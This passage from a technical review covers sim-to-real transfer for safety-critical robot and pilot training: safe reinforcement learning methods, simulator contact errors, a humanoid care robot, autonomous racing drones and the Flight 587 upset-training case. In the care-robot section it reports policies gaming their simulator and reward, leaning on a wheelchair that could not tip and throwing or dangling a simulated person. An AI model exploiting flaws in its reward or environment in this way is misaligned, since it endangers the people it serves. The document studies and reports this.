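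They reply mainly with experimental results. On the Go1, SPiDR lost no more reward than domain randomization did when moved from simulation to the real robot, and the team saw no noticeable loss in walking quality in the 75 videos they published. On the car, caution improved performance because it prevented overshooting. In simulation, SPiDR came close to the best achievable reward on several tasks while staying within the limit. In a pole-balancing task, one value of $\lambda$ kept the cost within budget across every range of motor strength they tried, but performance dropped somewhat.

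The SPiDR paper also compares its method with the simplest cautious one, which is to train with a stricter safety limit than the real one. This brought the real car closer to the real limit but not within it, even with a training limit of zero. The learning algorithm could not find a policy that met a limit of zero. A stricter limit also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds little on a straight stretch where the simulators agree.

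This is good evidence that caution was compatible with success in these two tasks, where the robot could be safer by driving more slowly or moving its joints less. A task that requires an action with an uncertain outcome, such as jumping a gap, would be a harder test. If $\lambda$ is too high in such a task, there may be no useful policy that fits the budget.

### Training against disturbances

Engineers can make training harder instead of penalizing uncertainty. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) do this by blending each action the agent chooses with a disturbance, which may be random noise or an action chosen by an opponent trained to raise the safety cost. Errors in the simulator's friction or mass also make actions turn out differently from what the agent intended, so training with disturbances should prepare it for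 those errors.

The agent trained this way, called the guide, only has to move around without breaking the limit. It receives a bonus for movement, because otherwise standing still would be a perfect solution. A second agent, the student, learns the real task in the new environment. The guide takes over as soon as an episode produces any cost.

This arrangement suits hazards that start with a minor safety violation, such as entering a marked danger zone. If the first violation is the crash itself, the guide takes over too late to prevent it.

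Zubia and colleagues prove that a guide will stay within the limit in the new environment if it does so under every version of the physics within a large enough distance of its training environment. The theorem does not guarantee that such a guide exists. It also doesn't specify how much interference to use, because a formula linking interference to that distance is known only for special cases. In their experiments, guides trained with interference tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transferred with no violations. The paper lists no test on a physical robot among its contributions.

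### Adding a laboratory stage

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu et al., 2023) adds a stage between the ordinary simulator and the real world. The policy first trains in simulation, then continues in a more realistic environment, with a learned shield to override unsafe actions. As and colleagues credit this work with strong tests on real robots, but point out that the intermediate simulator takes a lot of computing power to run.

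The extra stage can expose errors that all the cheap simulators share, which comparing those simulators with each other cannot reliably do. It only helps when the laboratory version correctly reproduces what the simulators get wrong.

### Guarantees for a known simplification

Engineers can get a stronger guarantee when they know exactly what their simulator leaves out. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies machines in which an inner layer affects an outer one but not the reverse. For example, a four-rotor drone's tilt determines how it accelerates, but its position does not affect its tilt.

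They train the policy on a simple model in which the drone tilts instantly to any commanded angle. On the full model, a separate controller has to turn the drone to that angle, which takes time. The probability that the drone stays in the safe region for the whole flight is then at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-a}\,\big(e_0+b\,M\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the risk that training allowed on the simple model, $e_0$ is the tilt error at the start, and $M$ is the total amount by which the commanded tilt may change during the flight. The number $a$ is the fraction of the tilt error left after each step, $b$ is how much error each change of command adds, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's motion.

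With $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.1$, $a=0.5$, $b=1$ and no initial error, a flight with $M=0.5$ has a guaranteed safety of 87.5%. With $M=5$ the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. $M$ grows as the drone manoeuvres, so the guarantee is most useful for short or gentle flights.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea only on a simulated drone. For each setting of the tilt controller, the drone had to fly from 100 starting points to a goal exactly on the edge of the safe region. It left the safe region only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. This agrees with the theory, but the proof assumes that the simple model is exactly right once the tilt is right, which leaves out wind, air resistance and any other error in the model of the drone's motion.

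### A humanoid and a small drone, November 2026

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a very small Crazyflie drone. Their method checks each policy update that PPO proposes during training. It accepts an update that is likely to keep the policy within the safety limit or bring it back quickly enough. Otherwise, it makes the closest update that meets this condition.

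In the walking task, for example, the G1's pelvis had to stay at least 67 cm above the ground, and its body could not lean more than about 20 degrees sideways. The drone had to keep 10 cm clear of obstacles, some of which flew towards it. In simulation, the method broke these limits far less often than ordinary PPO and earned similar rewards. In the squatting task, PPO with a safety penalty did about equally well once the team had tuned the size of the penalty, so the method's main benefit may be that it needs less tuning.

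The team then ran the policies on the real robots without further training. The G1 performed its movements, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The team did not report the number of flight trials, so the flights show that such a transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

The mathematical guarantee limits how far the policy can exceed the safety limit in its training environment, but does not account for differences between that environment and the real one. To transfer the policy, Mestres and colleagues relied on domain randomization, the same method that failed to keep SPiDR's two robots within their safety limits. They also acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of the proof's conditions, including the required number of simulated runs.

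### Testing a policy before it acts

Tangri and Calliess propose a check that does not depend on the simulator's quality. Their method, Dejavu, needs a policy that already works safely in the real world. It records what happens under that policy, then uses the recordings to estimate how unsafe a new policy trained in simulation would have been.

Dejavu does this by reweighting each recording. Costs count double if the new policy would have been twice as likely to take the recorded actions, and half if it would have been half as likely. Dejavu then calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost and deploys the policy only if that bound is within the limit. With a poor simulator, the test needs more data or rejects more good policies, but the guarantee still holds. Dejavu also divides one allowed failure probability, such as 5%, across all future tests, so that the chance of ever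 deploying an unsafe policy stays below it.

This works only if the new policy behaves much like the old one. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the last action has a weight of about 117, and a handful of recordings can dominate the estimate. If the old policy never takes an action, there are no recordings of it to reweight. Dejavu therefore suits gradual improvements to a machine already in service, but cannot be used to approve the first policy a robot runs. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators, and list no trial on a physical robot among their contributions.

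## Where simulated physics is least reliable: impacts, tipping and fast flight

SPiDR makes a policy more cautious where simulators disagree. Engineers can also correct the simulator itself. The physics that most needs correcting is often that of failures, such as collisions, tipping over, and loss of control at high speed.

Simulators are weak at modelling impacts, tipping and fast flight, partly because forces change abruptly when hard objects meet. A hard impact can last about a millisecond. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a care robot in a simulator that updates its physics 120 times per second, so a whole impact can fall between two updates. Small errors also grow quickly once something starts to topple. A thin pole with a weight on top, 1 m above the floor, that starts at a lean of 1 degree will lean by about 11 degrees a second later. An error of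 half a degree in the simulated starting angle grows to almost 6 degrees in the same time. Engineers also have little real data for checking a simulator near failure, such as when an airliner stalls, because collecting it puts the machine at risk.

Physics engines, the programs that calculate simulated motion, also deliberately simplify contact. The exact equations for rigid objects require that surfaces never pass through each other, that contact forces push but never pull, and that friction opposes sliding up to a limit set by how hard the surfaces press together. Solving these equations is slow and can become unstable. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two common shortcuts. Some engines let objects sink slightly into each other and then push them apart like a spring. Others replace the smooth limit on friction with a flat-sided approximation, which can make the friction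 point in the wrong direction. These shortcuts keep simulators fast and stable but cause errors in how objects spin, slow down and travel after an impact.

### How a small error in bounce or friction changes the outcome

Suppose a heavy robot hand hits a light block that is resting on a table. The hand moves at speed $u$, and the coefficient of restitution $e$ measures the bounce, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect rebound. The block leaves the hand at speed $(1+e)u$ and slides until friction stops it, after a distance of

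$$d=\frac{\big((1+e)\,u\big)^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between block and table, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The hand moves at 1 m per second, and the edge of the table is 45 cm from the block.

| | Bounce $e$ | Friction $\mu$ | Sliding distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.5 | 0.30 | 38 cm | Stays on the table |
| Real block is bouncier | 0.7 | 0.30 | 49 cm | Falls off |
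| Real table is more slippery | 0.5 | 0.25 | 46 cm | Falls off |

An error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient adds only 8 cm to the slide, but that is enough to send the block over the edge. Training can make such errors more dangerous. If the reward favours moving the block as far as possible, the policy learns to hit it hard enough to slide almost to the edge in simulation. Any error that lengthens the real slide then makes the block fall.

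### The wheelchair that could not tip over

Miller and colleagues trained AIREC, a humanoid robot with 35 joints, to lift a person out of bed and lower them into a wheelchair. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, where the wheelchair was fixed in place. Some policies learned to push hard on the chair while lowering the person because this helped position them, but a real chair would have tipped over.

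The simulated wheelchair could withstand any force, but a rough calculation shows that a real one tips easily. Suppose an empty wheelchair with its brakes on has a mass of 15 kg, and its weight acts 25 cm from the wheels it would tip over. A horizontal push at a height of 60 cm tips it once the force exceeds 15 × 9.81 × 0.25 / 0.6, or about 61 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 6 kg bag.

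A catastrophe penalty for tipping the chair would not have helped, because the simulated chair had the right shape and position but could never tip when pushed.

The team fixed this by enlarging the chair's collision shape, the outline that the physics engine uses to detect contact. The simulated robot then had to work around a chair bigger than the real one, and this stopped the real robot from touching the chair. The fix avoided the need to simulate a tipping chair accurately. However, the chair was a compact Japanese model with a seat only 40 cm wide, and a larger outline leaves less room for lowering a person into it. A policy might also still lean on the enlarged outline in simulation, which would leave the real robot without support at that point.

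The policies had exploited a simulator error, much as Jakobi's controller relied on turning exactly ninety degrees and Miki's walking policy relied on sloping stair risers. A trained policy is more likely than a machine moving at random to encounter such errors, at least when they make the task easier.

Policies can also exploit a badly designed reward. In a comparison version of the task, the reward depended on how close the person was to the chair, not on how the robot carried them. On the longer route, policies from two of five training runs launched the simulated person into the air, and a policy from another run carried them upside down by the ankles. More accurate physics would not necessarily prevent this, because throwing a person can also move them towards a chair in the real world. Miller and colleagues prevented it by rewarding transport only while the robot kept the person close,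 but that change would not have revealed the problem with the wheelchair.

### Stopping before the robot tips

The robot itself could also tip over, and here the team did use a catastrophe penalty. AIREC has a built-in monitor that tracks its zero-moment point, roughly the spot on the floor where its weight and movement together press down. If this point leaves a 12 cm square, the robot makes an emergency stop. For movement at a constant height, the position of the point in one direction is

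$$p=x-\frac{z\,a}{g}$$

where $x$ is the position of the centre of mass, $z$ is its height and $a$ is its horizontal acceleration. If the centre of mass is 80 cm up and directly above the middle of the square, an acceleration of just 0.74 m/s² moves the point 6 cm, to the edge.

Miller and colleagues copied this rule into the simulator. Leaving the square ended the episode and carried a 1,000-point penalty. The policy received the position of the point as an input. Because the episode ended while the robot was still upright, the simulator never had to calculate a fall.

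The real robot lifted the 15 kg mannequin from the bed and placed it in the chair, with the chair facing either way. The team had loosely wrapped the mannequin's wrists and knees together to make it easier to handle. But the robot was replaying movements recorded in the simulator, without adjusting them to what was happening. The team also had to slow the movements to a third of their original speed, because the faster the real joints moved, the less they behaved like the simulated ones.

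The same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the team does not report how often. Hard limits on joint force and position often stopped the robot during the final placement, a problem the team could not solve directly. The demonstration shows that the movements are physically possible, but it does not test whether the policy would react to a slip and keep a patient safe. In simulation, the team trained policies against random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons, and these policies learned to hold the person more tightly.

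### CLASH: correcting simulated collisions with ten real ones

Enlarging the wheelchair worked because the robot did not need to touch it. In other tasks, the robot has to hit an object, and the simulator has to predict what happens next. He and colleagues studied a robot arm that strikes small blocks across a table. They replaced the collision calculations in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, with a neural network that they corrected using about ten real impacts.

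Their network is a surrogate model, a fast stand-in for a slower calculation. It predicts the objects' motion just after a collision from their motion just before it and the friction and damping of the surfaces. Damping here controls how much the objects bounce. The team first trained the network on 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo, with friction, damping, speed and point of impact chosen at random. From these, the network learned how collisions work in general, but also learned MuJoCo's errors.

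They then hit real blocks and recorded the results with 16 motion-capture cameras. The correction has two steps:

1. *Fit the surfaces.* The team measured friction with the table from how the blocks slid to a stop. For the other properties, they kept the network fixed and searched for the values that made its predictions best match the real collisions.
2. *Adjust the network.* They then kept those values fixed and trained the network itself on the same collisions, but only for ten small steps.

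In symbols, the first step looks for the surface properties $P$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f(S_i,P)-S'_i\right\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network, $S_i$ is the measured motion before collision $i$, $S'_i$ is the motion afterwards, and $N$ is 10. There are only a few properties to find, so ten collisions can be enough. The second step covers effects that no setting of friction or damping can reproduce, such as the slight give of a plastic block. It has to be short because a network with thousands of adjustable numbers could simply memorize ten examples.

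The team tested the predictions on another 100 real collisions for each combination of material and surface. The table shows the share of predictions within 10% of the measured motion.

| Block | MuJoCo, tuned on real data | Network trained on ten real collisions alone | CLASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-cylinder | 64% | 42% | 76% |
| Square | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| Triangle | 49% | 36% | 54% |

A model trained on ten real collisions alone was worse than the ordinary simulator. The collisions were useful for correcting a network already trained in simulation. Even so, almost half the corrected predictions for the square and the triangle were off by more than 10%. One remaining problem is spin. MuJoCo reproduced fairly well how a sliding block slows down, but not how its rotation slows.

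To test whether more accurate simulated collisions produce better policies, He and colleagues trained one policy in ordinary MuJoCo and one in the corrected simulator. Each had to push a semi-cylinder along a marked route with a series of strikes, and lost 10 points if the block left the permitted area. The real arm then ran each policy ten times on each of three routes. With the corrected simulator, successes rose from 4 to 8 on the easiest route, from 2 to 5 on the second and from 1 to 5 on the hardest, or from 7 to 18 out of 30 overall. A gap that large is unlikely to come from luck in the trials alone, but each simulator produced only one policy, so luck in training could account for part of it.

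This is a manipulation task, not a test of disaster avoidance, since a block that leaves the marked area does no damage. The success rates also don't separate those failures from strikes that pushed the block the wrong way. The simulated impacts were gentle, at 0.2 to 0.8 m per second, and each new shape needs its own collision model. The result still supports one part of the argument about avoidance, which is that correcting the simulated impact can greatly improve the real policy when success depends on what happens after the impact.

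### Swift: fifty seconds of real flight

Racing drones fly through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km per hour, which makes the forces from the air hard to calculate. Motion blur also degrades the camera images, so the drone's estimate of its position drifts. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in real races, using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer.

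In training, Swift's policy earned reward for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view. Hitting a gate or the ground subtracted 5 points and ended the episode. The first stage of training ran 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. The simulator already included the battery's falling voltage and a model of air forces fitted to real flights on the same track.

The team then flew this first policy on the real track for three complete runs, about 50 seconds in total. Motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's exact position, so it could fly at racing speed without relying on its own position estimate, which drifts. The recordings showed two kinds of error in the simulator.

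The first was in the physics. At each recorded moment, the team compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulated one. These differences were largely predictable: the same manoeuvre produced much the same error each time. The corrected simulator therefore looks up the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and adds their average error:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=a_{\text{sim}}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(a_i^{\text{real}}-a_i^{\text{sim}}\right)$$

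The second was in perception, where the drone's estimates of its position, speed and tilt differed from the true values. These errors varied at random from flight to flight, so a single average would have been misleading. The team instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can produce many plausible error curves from a few examples. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, using error curves drawn from this model. A second round of real flights and corrections made almost no difference.

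To test the correction, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed path. All four finished the course under ideal conditions. When the team added realistic aerodynamic forces or position errors, Swift still finished every time, while none of the other three completed a lap.

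That comparison favours Swift, because the position errors in the test came from the same model that Swift had trained on. The team acknowledges that it is not entirely fair to compare a method that has real data with methods that lack it. When they gave the other three controllers that model, all three improved, but still only Swift reliably completed the track. The result does not show that randomization fails in general, as a later racing drone relied on it heavily.

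### Why a little real experience was enough

Swift and CLASH both depended on real data collected close to the conditions that mattered. Slow flights would not have shown how the air behaves at 100 km per hour, and data from a sliding block would not have shown how it bounces. In both cases, the real data showed where the simulator was wrong, and the practice took place in simulation. Hwangbo's motor model, learned from four minutes of movement, made a similar contribution to ANYmal.

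Neither team had to record a disaster, because Swift's corrections came from complete runs and the blocks in CLASH survived being hit. This works when a machine can approach its limit and return safely. Swift's corrections are also local, and its simulator always bases them on the five nearest recorded moments, even when the drone is doing something unlike any of them, such as tumbling after a collision. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train Swift to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works.

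### What made the racing drones crash

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its 10 losses, 4 followed a collision with the opponent, 4 followed a collision with a gate, and 2 happened because it was slower. Swift therefore lost about a third of its races after a collision. This is still an excellent result for a racing drone, but that collision rate would be far too high for a delivery drone.

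Some of those crashes result from the reward, because a policy that gains from every increase in speed will accept some risk of the 5-point crash penalty. Human pilots could slow down once they were safely ahead, but Swift could not sense its opponent and flew just as fast when it was leading.

The next major win came in April 2025 at a competition in Abu Dhabi, where a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Swift's races had taken place in a controlled laboratory setting, as DeGeurin (2026) points out in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. In Abu Dhabi, the organizers chose the hall, built the drones and banned motion-capture systems. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that their drone reached a top speed of 28 m per second with a single camera. In the final, neither their drone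 nor the human pilot recorded a finishing time.

The Delft team instead fitted their simulator's settings to recordings of high-speed flight and added air-resistance effects that had appeared only at those speeds. They then randomized the settings around the fitted values, by 40 to 50% for most policies. During the fastest lap, the forces measured on the real drone sometimes exceeded those in the fitted model by more than 30%, but the drone still flew stably.

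The simulator predicted real lap times well but crash rates poorly. In simulation, every policy succeeded about 90% of the time. In reality, the slowest policy did nearly as well, succeeding in 38 of 43 flights, but the policy that won the competition's time trial succeeded in only 5 of 7. Bahnam and colleagues explain that errors in the drone's estimate of its own position caused some of the real crashes. The simulator did not model these errors accurately, and they had trained the control policy as if the estimate were perfect.

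| Drone | Cause of the crash | Known crashes | Present in simulated training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Gate | 4 lost races | Yes |
| Swift | Opponent's drone | 4 lost races | No |
| MonoRace | Accelerometer pushed past its limit | Several, including 2 of the 7 flights above | No |
| MonoRace | Electrical interference with the camera | 2 in 10 recorded flights | No |
| MonoRace | Another team's drone | 1, in a four-drone race | No |

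Most of these causes are coverage problems. The accelerometer could measure up to 16 times the acceleration of gravity, and hard turns combined with vibration took it beyond that. Its readings then became badly wrong, and the drone lost track of where it was. The team fixed this by comparing each reading with the acceleration predicted by the simulator's model of the drone. If the two differed by more than 22 m/s², the drone used the model's prediction in place of the sensor's reading. The winning time-trial policy crashed in 2 of 4 flights without this fix and in none of 3 with it. That is encouraging, but by the calculation used earlier for clean records, three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

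### Adding opponents to the simulator

Collisions with other drones can be addressed more directly, by putting other drones in the simulator. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulated races of four drones. They also simulated downwash, the column of air a drone pushes down, which can destabilize another drone below it. Their model is coarse, representing the moving air with 96 particles released by each rotor at every step.

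How well the drones avoided each other depended heavily on the opponents they had trained against. Policies that had trained alone all took the same fast line, and in simulated four-drone races they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Four policies that trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly, but they did so by settling on separate routes. When copies of one such policy raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course on average. The best method trained a policy against its own earlier versions and a varied group of 20 others, including some that ignored the other drones. This cut the simulated crash rate from 78% to 23%, averaged over races with one to eight drones, and added only 0.03 seconds per lap in the main simulated comparison.

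The policy then flew real drones without further training. The table gives the average share of the three-lap race that each pilot flew before finishing or crashing.

| Real race | Autonomous drones | Human champion |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three autonomous drones | 100% | – |
| Four autonomous drones | 91% | – |
| One autonomous drone against the human | 100% | 53% |
| Three autonomous drones against the human | 92% | 58% |

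The human pilot was Schaepper, who had also raced Swift. In nine races against him, the autonomous drones touched his drone once. He usually trailed and took growing risks to catch up, and many of his races ended when he hit a gate or lost control. He finished all ten trials when he flew alone, so his low completion rate in races is partly due to how people race and doesn't measure how safely they can fly.

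These races are good evidence that avoidance of moving opponents can transfer to real drones at up to 22 m per second. The evidence that training against varied opponents reduces crashes comes only from simulation, because the reported real races did not include the policies trained alone or in a fixed group. Even the best policy became much less reliable when it flew with more drones than it had in training, completing an average of 56% of the course in simulations with eight drones.

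The reward may also affect transfer. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), a study of two-drone races, reports that policies rewarded for winning transferred more reliably to real drones than policies rewarded for steady progress along the track. Both kinds of policy had trained in the same simulator with the same randomization.

*On Your Own* (2025) lists safety, better transfer from simulation, and mixed races between human pilots and autonomous drones among the field's unsolved problems. The policy that Geles and colleagues trained received the position and speed of every drone from motion-capture cameras. Without those cameras, each drone would have to detect its opponents with its own onboard camera, which could not see one approaching from behind.

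## Airline pilots trained on simulated upsets and stalls

Airline pilots also use simulators to practise for disasters that should never happen in service, such as upsets and full stalls. In an upset, the aircraft pitches or rolls so far that the crew may lose control. In a full stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. According to Boeing figures cited in *Preliminary Results of an Experiment to Evaluate Transfer* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2007), loss of control caused 33 of 112 airliner accidents between 1991 and 2000, and a third of the deaths.

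Pilots can reason about forces that a simulator doesn't reproduce, and an instructor can warn them that it is inaccurate. A trained policy lacks this understanding, so pilots' experience is better evidence about simulators than about how a trained policy learns.

### The loss of Flight 587's tail fin

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747. About a minute and a half later its tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer*, in 2004.

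The aircraft twice flew through the 747's wake, the swirling air that a large aircraft leaves behind. The second time, it was already banked 23° to the left, and the wake would have rolled it about 10° further. A small turn of the control wheel would have corrected this. The first officer, who was flying, turned the wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. He then applied full rudder left, right, left and right again, within about seven seconds.

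The rudder is a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. It rolls the aircraft only indirectly, because the nose has to swing first so that the air meets the aircraft from one side. The roll therefore comes late, and a pilot who uses the rudder to level the wings can end up fighting a motion he caused. On Flight 587, each rudder reversal increased the sideways angle, until the load on the fin was about twice the highest load engineers expect in service. The fin was as strong as its design required. If the first officer had stopped moving the rudder at any time before the fin broke, the aircraft's natural stability would have straightened it.

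### An exercise with disabled controls

The first officer had taken American's upset course, the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10° one way and then more than 90° the other way. American had programmed the simulator to ignore the pilot's roll and rudder controls at first so that the aircraft would reach this steep bank. The pilots did not know this, and instructors told them to react quickly.

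| | Simulator exercise | Real A300-600 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll in a wake | 10° one way, then past 90° the other way | Usually 30° or less in pilots' reports on large airliners, never above 60° |
| Effect of the controls | None until the bank reached 50° or 10 seconds had passed | Immediate |
| Rudder pedal travel at 240 knots (444 km/h) | 10.3° to 18.9° when pilots pushed fully | Limited to 7.9° |

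In 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise with four prescribed recovery methods, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° with every method, so a pilot could not learn from the exercise that full rudder was excessive. The simulator also did not reproduce the large sideways loads that full rudder causes in a real aircraft, so there was no penalty, in reinforcement learning terms, for overusing the rudder.

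The Board concluded that the exercise might have given pilots "negative training", practice that teaches a harmful response. It could have led the first officer to expect a wake to roll the aircraft violently and to respond with large control movements. It could also have made his mistake harder to notice. When his own controls rolled the real aircraft hard to the right, the motion resembled the second, larger roll in the exercise, so he may have blamed the wake and pushed the controls the other way.

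Trained policies often find and exploit a simulator's errors on their own, but the designers of this exercise added the error deliberately. Their aim was reasonable, since pilots cannot practise recovering from a steep bank unless the simulator puts them in one. After the crash, American adopted a simpler method. Without mentioning a heavy jet, the instructor now puts the simulated aircraft into an upset, freezes it while they discuss the situation, and then hands over working controls.

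### How much the training contributed

The Board found that the probable cause was the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's upset course as contributing factors.

The rudder system became more sensitive as the aircraft flew faster. At 240 knots, the pedals could move only about 30% as far as they did when pilots checked the rudder on the ground. They also took less force to move than those of any other airliner the Board compared. A pilot could therefore apply full rudder while believing he had used about a third of it. Neither Airbus's manual nor American's gave figures for how much the pedal travel shrank with speed.

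The Board voted to list the rudder design ahead of the training, reversing its staff's order. Carol Carmody, one of two members who objected, argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in some 16 million hours of testing and service until a pilot who had taken this course flew it. She added that investigators found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took the course. A captain who flew with him in 1997 recalled that the first officer made rapid, full rudder movements in a wake and insisted that the course had taught him to.

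This is better evidence about the classroom training than about the simulator exercises. The first officer attended the classroom part in March 1997 but did not fly the exercises until that November, so the flight with the captain may have come before the exercises. The classroom training described the rudder as the most effective roll control when the wings meet the air at a steep angle, but an instructor also told pilots to apply only a little of it, smoothly. The Board judged that the first officer already tended to overreact to wakes. The effects of his temperament, his training and the pedals cannot be separated from one crash, so the Board wrote only that the simulator exercise "could have" affected him.

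Airbus and American each blamed the other. According to AIN's *Airbus, airline react to NTSB findings* (2007), Airbus said the rudder's sensitivity was irrelevant because the first officer had pressed the pedals so hard, and that it had told American several times that the airline's training was wrong. FlightGlobal's *NTSB says design must be modified and that airline's training also contributed* reports American's reply that the rudder was unexpectedly sensitive. American cited a ground test in which three pilots, including one from Airbus, could not hold the rudder at half travel, according to AVweb's *Focus Still On Rudder Control*. Sobie reported from the public hearing that the airline also argued its instructors would not have taught such rudder movements.

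American had warnings about its simulators. In May 1997, one of its own flight operations managers wrote that they did not behave like the real aircraft near a stall and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. A month later, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote in an internal letter that he had discussed with the airline how training simulators were especially inaccurate at large sideways angles, and how pilots might draw the wrong conclusion from using the rudder in them. The Board later reached the same conclusion about the exercise. American's engineers testified that the exercises had stayed within the range of valid simulator data.

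### Testing simulator-trained pilots in a real aircraft

Rogers and colleagues measured the transfer of upset training directly, in an experiment funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used a small aerobatic aircraft, because putting an airliner into a serious upset would have been illegal and dangerous.

Researchers recruited 60 student pilots with no aerobatic experience. Half received ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, a desktop computer program. The other half received no upset training. In the flight tests, a safety pilot put a Beech Bonanza into four different upsets while the student's eyes were closed. Each time, the student then opened their eyes, took the controls and tried to return to level flight. A generator failure ended the tests after 58 students had flown, 30 of them trained.

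| Upset | Time to recover, trained / untrained | Altitude lost, trained / untrained | Failed recoveries, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose high, upright | 11.1 s / 12.3 s | 4 m / gained 36 m | 1 of 30 / 2 of 28 |
| Nose low, upright | 6.0 s / 8.2 s | 280 m / 305 m | 2 of 30 / 0 of 28 |
| Nose high, inverted | 9.1 s / 12.0 s | 172 m / 164 m | 2 of 30 / 1 of 28 |
| Nose low, inverted | 7.4 s / 8.3 s | 393 m / 379 m | 1 of 30 / 5 of 28 |

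The team compared the groups on nine measures in each of four upsets, and they report that trained pilots did significantly better on 16 of the 36 comparisons. The trained pilots generally adjusted engine power sooner and pulled out of dives harder, and they recovered faster in two of the upsets. The researchers mention a correction for multiple comparisons, but the published p-values appear to be uncorrected. With the usual correction for nine measures per upset, 10 of the 16 differences remain significant.

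None of the 16 was in altitude loss, which the team had treated as a main sign of a good recovery and which determines whether an aircraft hits the ground. Trained pilots also failed to recover about as often as untrained ones, in 6 of 120 upsets compared with 8 of 112. The gap was widest in the inverted dive, but a difference at least that favourable to the trained group would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Recording equipment failures and other problems left complete data for only 160 of the 232 upsets.

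A mismatch between the training and the test aircraft partly explains these results. The instructors had developed the nose-high recovery in a standard Bonanza, which has to bank further to let its nose drop. The aerobatic Bonanza used in the tests had a more powerful engine and could fly over the top with its wings level. Untrained pilots who used this "incorrect" method sometimes lost less altitude than trained pilots who followed their training. In the dives, trained pilots levelled the wings before pulling up, as instructed, while untrained pilots tended to do both at once. Levelling first protects the wings from uneven loads, but the test flights stayed so far below the Bonanza's limits that the trained pilots lost extra height for protection they didn't need.

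The trained pilots also pulled out of dives less hard than they had practised. In training they had pulled 4 g, four times the force of gravity, but they averaged at most 3.5 g in the real aircraft. A desktop simulator cannot reproduce that force, and its controls take little effort to move, whereas the real ones have to be pulled very hard in a dive. The pilots went back to the small control movements of ordinary flying, and said afterwards that under stress they had barely noticed how far they were moving the controls.

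This experiment shows some transfer, but it does not isolate the simulator's effect, because the untrained group had no classroom teaching either. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) describes the second phase of the project, which used a different aircraft. The team had planned to teach both nose-high methods in that phase and to press pilots harder to use large control movements.

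More realistic forces can also make training harder to complete. Leland, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, trained one group on the desktop program and another in a simulator mounted on a centrifuge, which can produce sustained g-forces. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009), a safety organization, reported that motion sickness limited some participants' training time. The comparison therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of realistic forces from the effect of the amount of practice.

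Rogers and colleagues review two older studies that found even less benefit. Valerie Gawron (2004) tested five groups of airline pilots on eight upsets in a modified Learjet and found no significant differences between groups with more and less upset training or aerobatic experience. Six of the eight upsets involved simulated malfunctions so severe that few pilots in any group recovered, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit. Jan Roessingh (2005) found that practice on a desktop simulator did not significantly improve pilots' aerobatic flying, but with only seven pilots in each group, he could have missed a moderate effect.

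### Why simulators left out the full stall

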